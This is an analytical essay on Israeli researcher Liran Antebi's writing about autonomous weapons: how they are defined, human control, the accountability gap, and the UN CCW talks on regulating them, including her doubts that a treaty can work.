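# Liran Antebi on autonomous weapons and their international regulation

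## Who Liran Antebi is and what counts as an autonomous weapon

Liran Antebi is an Israeli researcher who writes about military robots, autonomous weapons and states' efforts to regulate them. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can find, select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats at the United Nations have discussed since 2014 whether to ban or restrict these weapons, which they usually call "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). Antebi doubts that a treaty will work. Much of what makes these weapons autonomous is software, which civilian industry also develops, and the leading military powers do not want the restrictions. She recommends that Israel keep its freedom of action and consider writing its own rules for its forces and arms industry.

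According to TPS's *Liran Antebi* (2017), a press agency's short biography, Antebi is a major in Israel's air force and has done reserve duty since 2004. Her doctoral dissertation at Tel Aviv University examined how military robots affect democracies' use of force in asymmetric conflicts, which are fought between very unequal opponents. By 2013, while still a doctoral student, she was a research fellow at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, where she also directed the programme on advanced technologies and national security, according to Tel Aviv University's *Researchers*. By September 2025 she was vice president of strategy at the company Shifters AI and a senior researcher at Tel Aviv University, according to CTech's *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world*. Her industry post is relevant when weighing her later remarks on military AI.

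Her position rests mainly on six INSS texts, all older than that report. *Who Will Stop the Robots?* (2013) explains the basic terms and predicts that limiting the technology will be difficult, if not impossible. In *Controlling Robots*, a 2014 book chapter, Antebi argues that existing arms control tools do not suit software. *The UN and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a short commentary from June 2015, criticises the UN for letting human rights organisations set the terms of the debate. *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) discusses Israel's interests, and *The Proliferation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 chapter, discusses the effects on war and the balance of power. The last and longest, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel* (2021), covers AI in general, with autonomous weapons as a test case. Its Hebrew original dates from September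 2020, so its account of the UN talks stops there.

Accounts of Antebi's career also tend to mention the UN, which she advised informally as a member of the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW). iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017) lists her among the members and describes an independent group with no official capacity in the UN process. The panel wrote its reports for the government experts at the UN talks. The German Federal Foreign Office paid for it, and the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) organised it with the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University. CTech's *The problem is not with the weapon, it is with the AI*, an interview apparently from late 2022, says Antebi advised the UN as a panel member, and Tel Aviv University describes the panel's work as cooperation with the UN.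 Both descriptions suggest a closer link than the panel had.

### Robots and levels of autonomy

In 2013 Antebi noted that people tend to confuse unmanned systems, robots and autonomous tools. The broadest of these terms is the unmanned platform, which she defines in the US Department of Defense's wording as a platform on land, in the air, at sea or in space with no human operator physically on board. A robot is a narrower category and must have sensors that monitor the surroundings and detect changes, a processor that determines the response, and "effectors" that carry out the response and change something in the world. A machine with simple versions of all three is still not a robot if a person does the thinking for it.

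Autonomy here means the machine's operational independence. Antebi divides it into four levels, which she takes from a US Department of Defense planning document and illustrates with her own household examples. She keeps these levels from 2013 to 2019, with small changes of wording.

1. A person operates the machine and makes every decision, as with a remote-controlled toy car.
2. A person authorises the machine, which then performs certain actions independently. Switching on a robotic vacuum cleaner is an authorisation of this kind.
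3. A person supervises the machine, which can carry out a wide range of actions. Either of them can start an action in response to sensor data, though the machine only within the tasks that its designers planned for it.
4. The machine receives its goals from a person, turns them into tasks and performs them unaided, including the planning and the choice of means.

Even at the fourth level, a person can step in, for example to abort the mission. "Full autonomy" in this scheme means that the machine needs no human after it is activated, though someone may still watch it. The levels also fit individual functions more naturally than whole machines. In 2013, Antebi gave the example of the American Predator drone, which took off, flew and landed with a high level of autonomy while a crew in a distant control room identified the target and guided the attack.

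Her definitions of an autonomous weapon are less consistent. In 2018 and 2019 she included systems that carry out military missions, including the use of lethal force, with little or no human involvement. Her 2021 definition is narrower and covers systems capable of a lethal operation without direct human input, as a result of the interaction between the system's computer and its environment. A weapon that needs its operator to press a button once might meet the earlier definition but would not meet the 2021 one. All the versions define the weapon by what it can do, not by how an army chooses to use it.

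### Automatic and autonomous

Antebi distinguishes autonomous weapons from automatic ones such as landmines, which also kill without anyone's approval. In 2019 she described an autonomous system as one that can carry out a task in an unfamiliar environment without an operator. An automatic system, in the Merriam-Webster definition she uses, has controls that make something happen without direct human control. A landmine reacts to a single parameter, weight, and explodes under whoever steps on it. An autonomous weapon opens fire based on more advanced parameters, such as temperature or motion, and does so selectively, according to other parameters that people have defined. A system can be both automatic and autonomous, since a fixed condition may trigger an action automatically while the system adapts that action to its surroundings.

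This distinction is less clear than it looks. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* counts landmines as autonomous and lethal, though it grants that nobody really thinks of them as killer robots. And if the difference depends on how many things a sensor measures and how well, then adding a second sensor to a mine makes it somewhat more autonomous. The requirement about unfamiliar environments is stricter, perhaps too strict. In the same chapter, Antebi reports a survey of existing weapons in which none could adapt to a new environment without human involvement. She could answer that a weapon can follow prewritten algorithms in a new place and adjust its action to conditions there without learning anything, and her definition does mention prewritten algorithms. Existing weapons could then still qualify as autonomous, but the remaining objection to counting the mine would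 be that it discriminates badly between targets, which is a matter of degree.

### Iron Dome, Harpy and Harop, and the Korean sentry

Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence system, calculates a rocket's flight path and where to intercept it faster than any person could. In 2014, Antebi listed it and the American Patriot among the few completely autonomous systems that existed, because both identify their targets independently and compute the most effective way to strike. But Israel requires a person to approve the interception, as Antebi wrote in 2018. This arrangement is called a human in the loop, which means the machine cannot act until a person agrees. Antebi attributes it to a decision in principle by the countries that use such systems. The system can work without this approval, so a government could stop requiring it.

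The target also matters. Antebi supposes that systems like Iron Dome meet almost no objections because they fire at rockets. In 2015 Antebi observed that even Human Rights Watch, which wants a total ban on lethal autonomous weapons, was distinguishing air defences more clearly than before from armed ground robots and autonomous aircraft. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) lists the features that have set most older sensor-triggered weapons apart: they were largely defensive, often stood in one place near their operator, and could engage only fixed types of target.

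Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy and Harop lack most of those limits. They are loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then destroy it by crashing into it. Antebi wrote in 2018 that most Israeli loitering munitions require a person to select the target and decide on the attack, but that the Harop and Harpy family has the technical ability to operate without human help, flying, loitering, locating a target by homing in on its radar signals and striking it. Radar emission is a narrow criterion, not much more complex than the weight that triggers a mine, but unlike mines, these weapons search for their targets.

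These munitions are also hard to classify in Antebi's own scheme. In 2014 she distinguished unmanned aircraft from missiles mainly because an aircraft can fly again, and secondarily because it can be selective about its targets. A Harop that has struck its target does not fly again, so by her criteria only selectivity distinguishes it from a missile.

Azerbaijan purportedly used a Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh and killed seven people, whom official Armenian sources described as volunteers. Antebi noted that some observers consider these seven the first victims of a "killer robot", but that nobody knows whether the Harop was operating autonomously. This is hard to tell from outside because a Harop leaves the same wreckage whether it homes in unaided or an operator steers it.

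Relying on a Human Rights Watch report, Antebi wrote in 2014 that South Korean robots in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas use heat and motion sensors and can identify and shoot people without human intervention. She considered most simple systems of this kind more selective than landmines. That is true, but heat and motion don't show whether a person is a soldier. Her description of the robots covers what they can do and leaves open whether South Korean soldiers ever let them fire on their own.

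All of these weapons, including Iron Dome, are autonomous if the definition is based on capability. A definition based on use would exclude Iron Dome as long as Israel keeps its approval rule, but an order that no foreign inspector would see could then make a weapon autonomous overnight.

### Why the UN talks need a definition

The choice between such definitions became a diplomatic problem in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. The convention is a general framework, with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a country can belong to the CCW without accepting any new protocol on autonomous weapons.

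CCW states decide by consensus, so each has a veto. Antebi pointed out in 2019 that superpowers and weak states formally have an equal say. Elsewhere she writes about how states might "vote" on a protocol, which understates the difficulty, because a majority would not be enough. SWP (2022) saw hardly any path to agreement while Russia opposed extending existing law.

The talks began in 2014 with informal meetings of experts, three of which had been held by the time of *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer, 2016). Later in 2016, the member states decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed the subject since. It first met in November 2017, after a session planned for August was cancelled for lack of money. Antebi reported that the GGE had not produced an accepted definition by April 2018, and she wrote in the 2021 memorandum that it still had not done so as of 2020.

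A protocol has to identify what it forbids, and the numbers Antebi uses show roughly how much depends on the wording. They come from a 2016 dataset by Heather Roff, a political scientist then at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes of the organisation Article 36. Roff and Moyes (2017) write in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* that they set out to cover the deployed weapons of the five largest arms exporters: the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France. They used public information to record, mostly as yes or no, whether each weapon could perform functions such as homing, navigation, target acquisition, the decision to engage, and learning.

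Antebi reports a total of 256 systems. Of these, 130 could acquire targets without human involvement, and 27 of the 130 could also decide to engage. None could learn on its own. The figures are now ten years old, and Israel was not among the five countries. Antebi also uses the term loosely when she calls all 256 systems autonomous. Homing was one of the functions that Roff and Moyes recorded, and homing missiles are decades old. In 2013 Antebi herself had excluded missiles from the category of unmanned tools. If an autonomous weapon must find, select and attack its targets, the 27 are the relevant group.

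A protocol drafted in 2016 would have covered 130 of these weapons with the threshold set at target acquisition, 27 with it set at the decision to engage, and none with it set at independent learning. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, noted that many nations already used defensive systems that fire under human supervision, and those nations have an obvious reason to resist a wide definition. A narrow definition suits a state that wants to appear cooperative while giving up little. China supported regulation but defined the weapons so narrowly that SWP doubted whether it really wanted to submit to any.

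iPRAW proposed a way around the problem. In a statement to the government experts in 2019, iPRAW asked them to imagine two weapons that both select and engage targets without human intervention, the first of which intercepts incoming munitions. A definition of autonomy puts both in one class, however much more the second can do. The panel therefore urged states to concentrate on human control, a concept whose relevance most of them already accepted.

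## Human control, accountability and the ethics of machine killing

The demand for human control rests partly on a fear that machines would kill more civilians than soldiers do. Antebi thinks they might kill fewer. She made this argument briefly in 2014 and expanded it in her June 2015 commentary for INSS, where she complained that apparently nobody had put the case for autonomous weapons to the UN meeting that April. The argument has four premises:

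- The machines do only what people have programmed them to do.
- People can write the programming so that it conforms to international law.
- Sensors and computing power can make the machines more precise than a human being.
- The machines take the place of soldiers, so fewer soldiers risk their lives.

In 2014 Antebi wrote that autonomous weapons "might even reduce the harm to innocents", provided that the programmers take care to minimise malfunctions and the commands are lawful. She cites two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, for the claim that machines are more precise than soldiers and follow instructions more faithfully. Neither of her two texts reports a test in which a machine did better than soldiers.

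### Testing the premises

The 2014 argument suits weapons that run on fixed rules better than weapons that learn. An obedient weapon is only as good as its instructions, and with modern AI it is also hard to say what those instructions are. A weapon that learns still follows its code, but nobody wrote into that code what it will do in a particular situation. In her 2021 memorandum, Antebi warns that AI systems sometimes produce unpredictable results because their assumptions differ from a person's, and that they cannot explain how they reached a result. An opponent can also exploit their weaknesses to deceive them.

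The memorandum most weakens the premise that autonomous weapons can be programmed to act lawfully. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. It also requires proportionality, which Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) explains as a ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm outweighs the expected military advantage. Antebi reports the objection that autonomous weapons have no decisive ability to tell the two groups apart, and adds that people lack it too. She is more worried about proportionality, because the assessment changes as the battle develops, often in several arenas at once. Her point seems to be that the law offers no single criterion that a programmer could encode.

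Antebi's definition of proportionality makes the task look easier than it is. She describes it as matching the harm done to a target to that target's importance to the enemy, which leaves out bystanders. A lawful weapon would have to estimate how many civilians are nearby and weigh their deaths against the military gain. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Antebi nearly withdraws the premise when she writes that it is difficult and perhaps impossible to foresee and program every decision an autonomous tool will face.

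One argument for autonomous weapons is that they could be used only where there are no civilians. Antebi pointed out in 2014, following the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, that some battlefields have none. Human Rights Watch replied that supporters of cluster munitions had made a similar argument. They said an army could lawfully fire the munitions at a lone military target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armies then used them widely in populated areas.

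Better sensors improve a weapon's aim, but it can still hit the wrong person. Human Rights Watch argued that telling a fighter from a civilian or a surrendering soldier also requires reading intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and body language. Antebi adds that AI systems adapt badly to environments they were not trained for, and that security agencies collect most of their data in routine times, not in combat. She compares this to preparing for the previous war. AI has become far more capable since she wrote this in 2020, but developers still cannot collect data from future wars.

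The premise about soldiers is the firmest, because a robot that enters a building first does spare the person who would otherwise have gone in. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that supporters claim this advantage, but reports a concern that leaders would resort to force more easily if fewer of their soldiers were at risk, shifting the burden of war towards civilians. That depends more on politics than on the weapon, and Antebi's argument about precision does not address it.

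### Relying on the machine and keeping a person in the loop

In the memorandum, Antebi argues that because people make serious errors too, it is better to rely on a machine if it is statistically less likely to err, even when nobody can explain its results. She makes an exception for areas where there is a decision in principle not to rely on machines, for example on moral or legal grounds.

That exception may cover most weapons. Antebi also writes that some human involvement is necessary, especially in systems that use lethal force, but she does not say how much. She recommends that Israel decide which systems will remain under human supervision and control, and that it prioritize AI that helps people over AI that replaces them until the technology has proved credible and safe.

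Antebi describes a dilemma about keeping a human in the loop but does not resolve it. Waiting for human approval may slow the system down, and other states or armed groups may not require it. Some systems work so fast that a person could not read an explanation before the moment to act had passed. In the extreme case, which she calls "hyperwar", events would move too quickly for any operator to understand or control.

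The consequences vary greatly between uses. Suppose a rocket is heading for a town and the operator of a defence system has a few seconds to approve an interception. The target is an object, its flight path is measurable, and waiting could let it land. Over hundreds of launches, an army can count how often the machine and the operator each misjudge the point of impact. If the machine errs less, Antebi's rule favours letting it fire. Approval may be nominal anyway, because no human could truly approve each interception if hundreds of missiles came at once, as The Jerusalem Post observed in an article on responsibility for autonomous weapons. Mistakes can still kill, because a stray interceptor can endanger a passenger aircraft.

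Now suppose the target is a man in a crowded market. A camera may follow him better than any soldier could, but someone has to judge whether he is a fighter, whether he is surrendering and how many people around him would die. Good results on a test range are little evidence that a machine can make these judgments. Waiting is also usually less dangerous than it is with a rocket, because an observer can keep following the man until he leaves the crowd. A state that trusts the machine with rockets could refuse to trust it here without contradicting itself, and Antebi's exception allows for that.

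Many real cases fall between the two. In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, described one in which a commander receives an AI recommendation to strike at 2:47 a.m., with a stated confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. Even if 0.94 is an accurate probability that the target is lawful, about six in a hundred such strikes would hit an unlawful target, and the number contains no information about bystanders. The commander is in the loop, but did not build the model and cannot fully audit it.

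Israel has faced similar criticism over Lavender, a system that its army used in Gaza. The Cove recounts an April 2024 report by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Personnel reportedly approved Lavender's recommendations after about twenty seconds and treated them as equivalent to human analysis. The Israeli army rejected the report's figures as baseless and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. If the officers were right, having a human in the loop took time but added very little judgement. Antebi's requirement of "a certain amount" of human involvement does not rule out approval of this kind.

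### The accountability gap

In 2015 Human Rights Watch considered whom a court could hold responsible if an autonomous weapon killed civilians whom nobody meant it to kill, and found serious obstacles in each case. The soldier who activated the weapon would be guilty only if he intended to commit a crime with it, which would be rare. His commander is responsible for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But a robot cannot form criminal intent, so it has not committed a crime for which he could be responsible. Even if a court ignored that, he might have had no reason to expect the attack, or no way to stop it if communications had failed or the weapon acted too fast.

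The case against the engineer is even weaker, since he may not have foreseen the attack, let alone intended it. The Jerusalem Post gives the example of Israel's Arrow missile defence system, whose development began 35 years before its first operational use. Victims could try to sue the company, but American law protects a contractor that follows government specifications and does not deliberately mislead the military. It also shields the military from suits over combat. Even without those immunities, victims would have to prove that very complex software was defective.

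Responsibility could instead fall on the state. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) proposes treating fully autonomous weapons that can change their own rules of operation as agents of the state that fields them, akin to state organs. The Jerusalem Post also puts responsibility on the state before the manufacturer and the soldiers. It warns that otherwise the last soldier in the chain may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure he could not prevent. State responsibility would give victims someone to hold to account, but it would not punish any person. Punishing individuals is a large part of what Human Rights Watch wants, and the remedy it proposed was a ban on the weapons.

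In her 2015 commentary for INSS, Antebi summarised this objection fairly. She agreed that putting a robot on trial is meaningless and that it makes little sense to prosecute an engineer years after the system was developed. She replied that autonomous vehicles raise the same question. The United States had recently allowed autonomous trucks on its highways, but only with a human driver involved in some of the operation, partly because nobody had solved the liability problem.

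This reply does not answer the objection, because if nobody is liable for the truck either, there are two gaps in liability instead of one. The American regulator dealt with the gap for trucks by keeping a person in the cab, which is roughly what critics of autonomous weapons ask for. The cases also differ because a weapon, unlike a truck, is supposed to kill. Compensation may be an adequate response when a truck hits someone, but the law on war crimes exists to deter and punish as well as to compensate. Human Rights Watch had already considered compensation without proof of fault, an idea proposed for other autonomous technologies, and found it insufficient for this reason. By 2021 Antebi herself was writing that the battlefield makes the problem worse, and that states which face no consequences may act recklessly.

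Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, has a better reply. According to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), which disputes his view, Heller points out that a soldier who kills civilians by accident has not committed a war crime either. The accountability gap is a concern only if it is larger than the one that exists when states use only human soldiers. Antebi could combine this with her point about obedience. If machines commit fewer deliberate atrocities, there will be fewer crimes to punish, and the remaining harm will mostly come from accidents that courts do not punish now. The argument then depends on how many accidents the machines cause, and Antebi gives no figures for that.

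### Israel's statement of April 2018

Israel's official position leaves little room for an accountability gap, because it denies that weapons make decisions. In April 2018, as Antebi reported that year, Israel told the government experts in Geneva that people operate all weapons, including autonomous ones, and that it is a mistake to describe these systems as making decisions by themselves. During development, people must obey the laws of war and consider the situations in which the weapon will operate. When forces plan and carry out an operation, the commander is responsible for using the system lawfully and must limit its use if necessary.

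Antebi's language is looser. In 2015 she wrote of weapons that "choose their targets without human involvement", and in 2021 of autonomous devices that "can make decisions about human life". She also wrote in 2021 that legal liability cannot be enforced when no person takes part in the decision. Israel holds that this never happens because there is always a commander.

Israel's wording makes it clear whom to investigate, but it does not enable a court to convict a commander of something he could neither foresee nor stop, a difficulty Human Rights Watch had raised three years earlier. Antebi's case for the weapons fits the Israeli description well, because a machine that only carries out commands is a tool in someone's hands. But her account of the risks describes a system that produces results its operators did not expect, which does not fit that description. Her obedience argument weakens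 and the accountability gap widens as a weapon becomes less predictable, as happens when it can learn.

### "Meaningful human control"

The best-known standard in the UN debate is "meaningful human control", which the organisation Article 36 introduced. It requires people to keep real, not just nominal, control over the use of force. Antebi wrote in 2018 that the term had recently lost standing. Its simple wording had made it easy to adopt but had caused practical problems, and some countries objected to human rights organisations leading the debate. She also cited unspecified political reasons.

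She was partly right. The Cove reports that 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the government experts in September 2025, so the term has survived. But the United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Britain's rules on military AI require "appropriate human oversight", although wider British defence doctrine also uses "meaningful human control". "Appropriate" leaves each army more room to decide how much control is enough. Israel also spoke of a suitable level of human input in 2018.

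The American wording is also weaker than Antebi suggests. She wrote in 2014 and 2018 that the Pentagon's directive bars its forces from buying or using weapons without a human in the operating loop. The version the Pentagon reissued in January 2023 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement, which is different from requiring a person to approve each attack.

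The UN process has not settled the matter. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, says the government experts adopted a heavily watered-down report in September 2026. The CCW review conference in November then agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument's legal status is unclear, and so is its content, including what standard of human control it might contain, if any.

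### The AI or the weapon

In her late 2022 interview with CTech, Antebi said that "the problem is not with the weapon, it is with the AI". She argued that people judge autonomous weapons harshly because they are lethal, but that autonomous cars can kill too. She wanted certainty that the AI is "fine and perfect" before anyone operates it, with or without a weapon attached. She wanted Israel's parliament to legislate on the ethical questions rather than leave them to Tesla's engineers, but thought its members did not know how to deal with technology this difficult.

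Perfection is a much higher standard than the one in her memorandum, which is only that the machine err less than people do. Few weapons or cars would ever be perfect. The comparison with cars also has the same weakness as in 2015. Faulty image recognition could kill someone in either case, and the problem would then be the AI. But a weapon, unlike a car, would still kill people even if its AI were flawless, and somebody would have to decide whom it may kill and how many bystanders may die.

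Antebi told an Israeli defence technology conference in February 2026 that ground systems still do not fully replace human beings and that they go ahead as support, according to Ynet's *Bots over boots*. She wanted them to become more autonomous and more intuitive, "primarily to reduce the risk to human life". Ynet introduced her as an INSS researcher and did not mention the post she had held at Shifters AI five months earlier.

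She pointed to Ukraine, where electronic interference pushes armies towards autonomous tools that depend less on communications. This is a stronger argument against keeping a human in the loop than the one about speed, because a jammed operator cannot approve anything. Jamming also widens the accountability gap, since the commander can no longer stop the weapon. Where communications work, the trend is towards fewer operators. Zvika Yarom of the Israeli manufacturer Elta told the conference that in the next stage one person will control several platforms and approve the courses of action that a system recommends. The Jerusalem Post wrote that a soldier who approves each strike by five drones is clearly in control, but that with fifty or a hundred drones the role becomes more symbolic than real.

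Asa Kasher, a philosopher who advises the Israeli army on ethics, told the same conference that he welcomes any system that works but is sceptical when it comes to international law. Gaza and Lebanon have no clear front lines, and he asked how anyone is to distinguish the sides there. He concluded from the way human beings tell one another apart that "you cannot achieve autonomy at all levels". Even when the target is legitimate, he said, the commander has to weigh the mission against the harm to uninvolved people. An unmanned bulldozer, such as the one Elta's parent company makes, can keep its driver out of danger without raising these problems. They arise when a ground robot also selects the people it shoots, and better navigation or more intuitive controls would not solve them.

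## Why Antebi doubts that a weapons treaty can work

Antebi has doubted since 2013 that a treaty on autonomous weapons can work. A government can decide alone that its ground robots will not select the people they shoot, but a treaty requires many governments to make the same decision and to have some reason to trust one another afterwards. Her reasons for doubt were mainly technical in 2014 and mainly political by 2019.

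### Why a ban on weapons alone would leak

Antebi made the technical case in her 2014 chapter. It has five steps:

1. A weapon's autonomy lies mainly in its software, because the algorithms in its processor determine what it does.
2. Civilian developers need the same kind of software for transport, industry, medicine and household machines.
3. Software is easier to transfer or steal than a physical weapon, and turning a civilian robot into an armed one may take only small changes.
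4. Existing arms control treaties depend on the consent of states and on the inspection of facilities, but people can develop robots at home.
5. If a treaty restricts only weapons, the capability will keep developing in civilian products and pass from there to armies and armed groups.

Her evidence for the third step is the market in small drones. By 2014, anyone with internet access and a credit card could buy one. Two export-control agreements, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, try to prevent the sale of certain machines, but some buyers could assemble these from parts.

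This shows that aircraft and components spread easily, but it is weaker evidence that the ability to attack the right target spreads easily too. A delivery robot's software is designed to avoid people, so somebody would still have to add a weapon and train the system to recognise an enemy. In her 2021 memorandum, Antebi herself lists the difficulty of adapting civilian technology to military use among the challenges of AI. That difficulty matters much less to a terrorist group that doesn't care whom it hits than to an army that wants a reliable weapon, so the spread she fears is more likely to produce crude weapons than reliable ones.

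### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Antebi considers the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a poor model for regulating autonomous weapons, although those older technologies also have civilian uses. Nuclear weapons require centrifuges and large, costly facilities, whereas autonomous systems require computer skills and increasingly cheap equipment. Robots also have far greater economic potential, so states would lose more by restricting them. States restricted the older weapons only after seeing the harm they caused when used.

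Even where inspectors have a facility to visit, they need the cooperation of the state that owns it. Antebi cites Iran and North Korea as examples of this weakness in the nuclear treaty. She adds that sanctions can take longer to arrange than the weapon takes to develop.

Antebi wrongly writes that all three treaties rely on inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a large scale after joining. Governments will sometimes accept a ban they cannot verify, but they may not keep it.

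### Waltz and the call for new tools

If treaties cannot stop these weapons from spreading, governments could stop trying. Antebi considers this option using the work of Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist who argued that the spread of nuclear weapons to more states would make war less likely by creating a better balance of deterrence. Applying his argument to robots would mean dropping the existing export controls and allowing an arms race.

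Antebi rejects the idea of stability through deterrence because of three risks. Technology may leak from civilian systems into weapons, a badly programmed machine may go out of control, and hackers may turn a machine against its operators or bystanders. Deterrence works by influencing a government's decision to attack, so it does little to prevent accidents. It also requires knowing whom to retaliate against, which would be hard with cheap machines built from civilian parts, though Antebi does not make this point. She later became less firm, and her 2021 memorandum lists both stability through deterrence and an arms race among the possible effects of AI in general.

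After rejecting both the existing treaties and free proliferation, Antebi calls in 2014 for "new arms control tools". These would have to cover civilian as well as military autonomy, and the UN and the leading states would develop them through a thorough discussion of how robots will affect humanity. She does not explain what an inspector would look for, which civilian software would need a licence, or what would happen to a state that refused.

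Antebi's own argument makes these details hard to supply. She doubts that states will restrict a technology with such economic potential. The only controls she thinks could work are limits on civilian software, which states have most reason to refuse because they would cost much more than a ban on weapons.

### Forbidding a use instead of a technology

A treaty can forbid one use of a technology while allowing others. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows factories to make chlorine but forbids armies to kill people with it. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995 before such weapons were in wide use, did not affect lasers in surgery or manufacturing. A protocol on autonomous weapons could likewise permit self-driving cars and forbid armies to field machines that select human targets. Leaks from civilian industry would make this rule easier to break, but the ban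 on chlorine as a weapon has the same weakness.

A weapons treaty can exist without the great powers. States adopted the ban on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China, and none of the three has joined since. Antebi uses this ban as an example of broad agreement that falls short of consensus, but she argues that some countries have not signed and nobody can force them to. In 2018 she made the same point about a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

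This is true, but a partial ban can still change what its members do, and it may make a weapon harder for other states to sell or defend in public. The greater difficulty is that few of the leading developers of autonomous weapons would join. Members can also leave when they feel threatened. In 2025, for example, five European neighbours of Russia gave notice that they would withdraw from the landmine ban.

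It is also harder to verify that a state has given up autonomous weapons than mines, which it can destroy in front of witnesses. A state can make a drone autonomous with a software update and reverse the update before an inspection. Antebi's dual-use argument is therefore most convincing as an argument about verification. States could outlaw these weapons, but they would struggle to find out whether others were obeying.

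### The 2015 complaint about the UN debate

In her 2015 commentary for INSS, Antebi blamed part of the problem on the groups leading the discussion. Human Rights Watch held five events in Geneva during the April meeting of CCW states, listed on the meeting's official UN website. Antebi thought that Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had largely set the tone, and that the UN was missing two opportunities as a result.

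Antebi suggested considering the weapons' benefits, such as greater precision and fewer dead soldiers. She said autonomous systems might also let the UN expand its peacekeeping forces without relying on national armies. She also suggested discussing limits on AI in general. She cited warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates about uncontrolled AI, and called human rights in war zones "a very important but relatively limited interest" by comparison.

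The complaint overstates the campaigners' power. They can influence the agenda, but they have no vote in the CCW, and every government that develops these weapons has a veto. Her point about AI in general is stronger, because a committee on weapons could easily miss dangers that arise elsewhere. But the campaigners did not cause that omission. The CCW exists to restrict particular conventional weapons, so its members could not have regulated civilian AI there even if the campaigners had stayed away.

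### The forecasts of 2018 to 2021

By 2018 Antebi was giving two reasons why the CCW could do little. The first was this narrow mandate. The convention covers only conventional weapons, mainly from the standpoint of international humanitarian law, so the wider dangers of AI are outside its remit. The second was that the leading countries in the technology did not want restrictions. Only 26 countries supported a preemptive ban (one adopted before a weapon is in wide use), and most of them were neither technological leaders nor powerful in other ways.

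Antebi reported that the United States saw no need for a specific working definition and considered the existing laws of war a strong framework. Russia complained that the expert group's debate was speculative and "cut off from reality". Britain, France and Israel also opposed discussing changes to international law.

She did not yet rule out success, and she took the creation of the expert group as a sign that states were serious. She also described an outcome that would need no protocol. States would agree that existing norms already require human involvement in the use of weapons, and this understanding could then bind all countries as customary law.

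Antebi was more pessimistic in 2019. She wrote that, judging by history, a lasting and successful security regime needs the support of most or all of the major powers. On that assumption, she put the probability of an effective regime for autonomous weapons at "next to zero". Even with a treaty, someone would have to supervise it and punish violations, and she thought sanctions unlikely.

The estimate depends on that assumption, but she offers little evidence for it. Her source for the lesson from history is her own 2014 chapter, which mentions that the three older treaties depended on powerful states but does not examine how the landmine ban has fared without such states. She also infers how countries might vote from many countries' failure to address a possible regime in 2015, but those countries may have been undecided.

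In the 2021 memorandum, Antebi also argues that Russia and the United States prefer to regulate a technology after it has developed, because they want the economic growth and military superiority it may bring. She adds that regulation is slow, and that systems that learn will be harder to define because they keep changing. She concludes that states will most likely not reach a consensus on a regulatory framework.

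### What Antebi expects if the weapons spread

Antebi expects no effective limits, so she devotes much of the 2019 chapter to what would happen without them. She predicts that autonomous weapons will probably become the mainstay of modern armies within about two decades, but she presents the consequences as theoretical possibilities.

If machines did much of the work and the fighting, population would matter less to a state's power. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist scholar of international relations, thought a nation was stronger if most of its people were between twenty and forty, the ages that supply most workers and soldiers. A small or ageing country with good technology could use machines in those roles and become much more powerful.

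The gap between rich and poor states would grow, because war would become too fast for armies that still relied on people. States and armed groups that fell behind might turn to terrorism or buy autonomous weapons on a black market. Antebi thinks this market could threaten peace more than the arms race, since its weapons would be less safe, less reliable and worse at distinguishing between targets.

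Leaders might also become more willing to go to war, a concern Human Rights Watch had already reported. Autonomous weapons would spare soldiers and make wars cheaper, and citizens might lose interest in politics. Antebi expects this effect to be limited if wars continue to kill civilians on either side. That seems optimistic, since the deaths of the other side's civilians do not always trouble voters.

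These predictions complicate her earlier arguments. The lower risk to soldiers also has a drawback if it makes leaders readier to use force. And if the technology becomes as cheap and accessible as she predicted in 2014, it should help weak states and armed groups catch up. The black market partly reconciles the two forecasts, since it would give the weak autonomous weapons, but worse ones.

### The expert group's progress since 2021

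The UN process has moved further than the 2021 memorandum suggested it would. In December 2021, CCW states told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). Stop Killer Robots, which had wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, called this "shockingly short of the outcome the world needs". In 2023 the states asked for something more definite, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The last phrase left open whether the instrument would be binding.

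The group also provisionally agreed on how to describe the weapons it was discussing. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Like Antebi's definitions, this one depends on what the weapon can do. According to the text, nothing was final until the group had agreed on everything.

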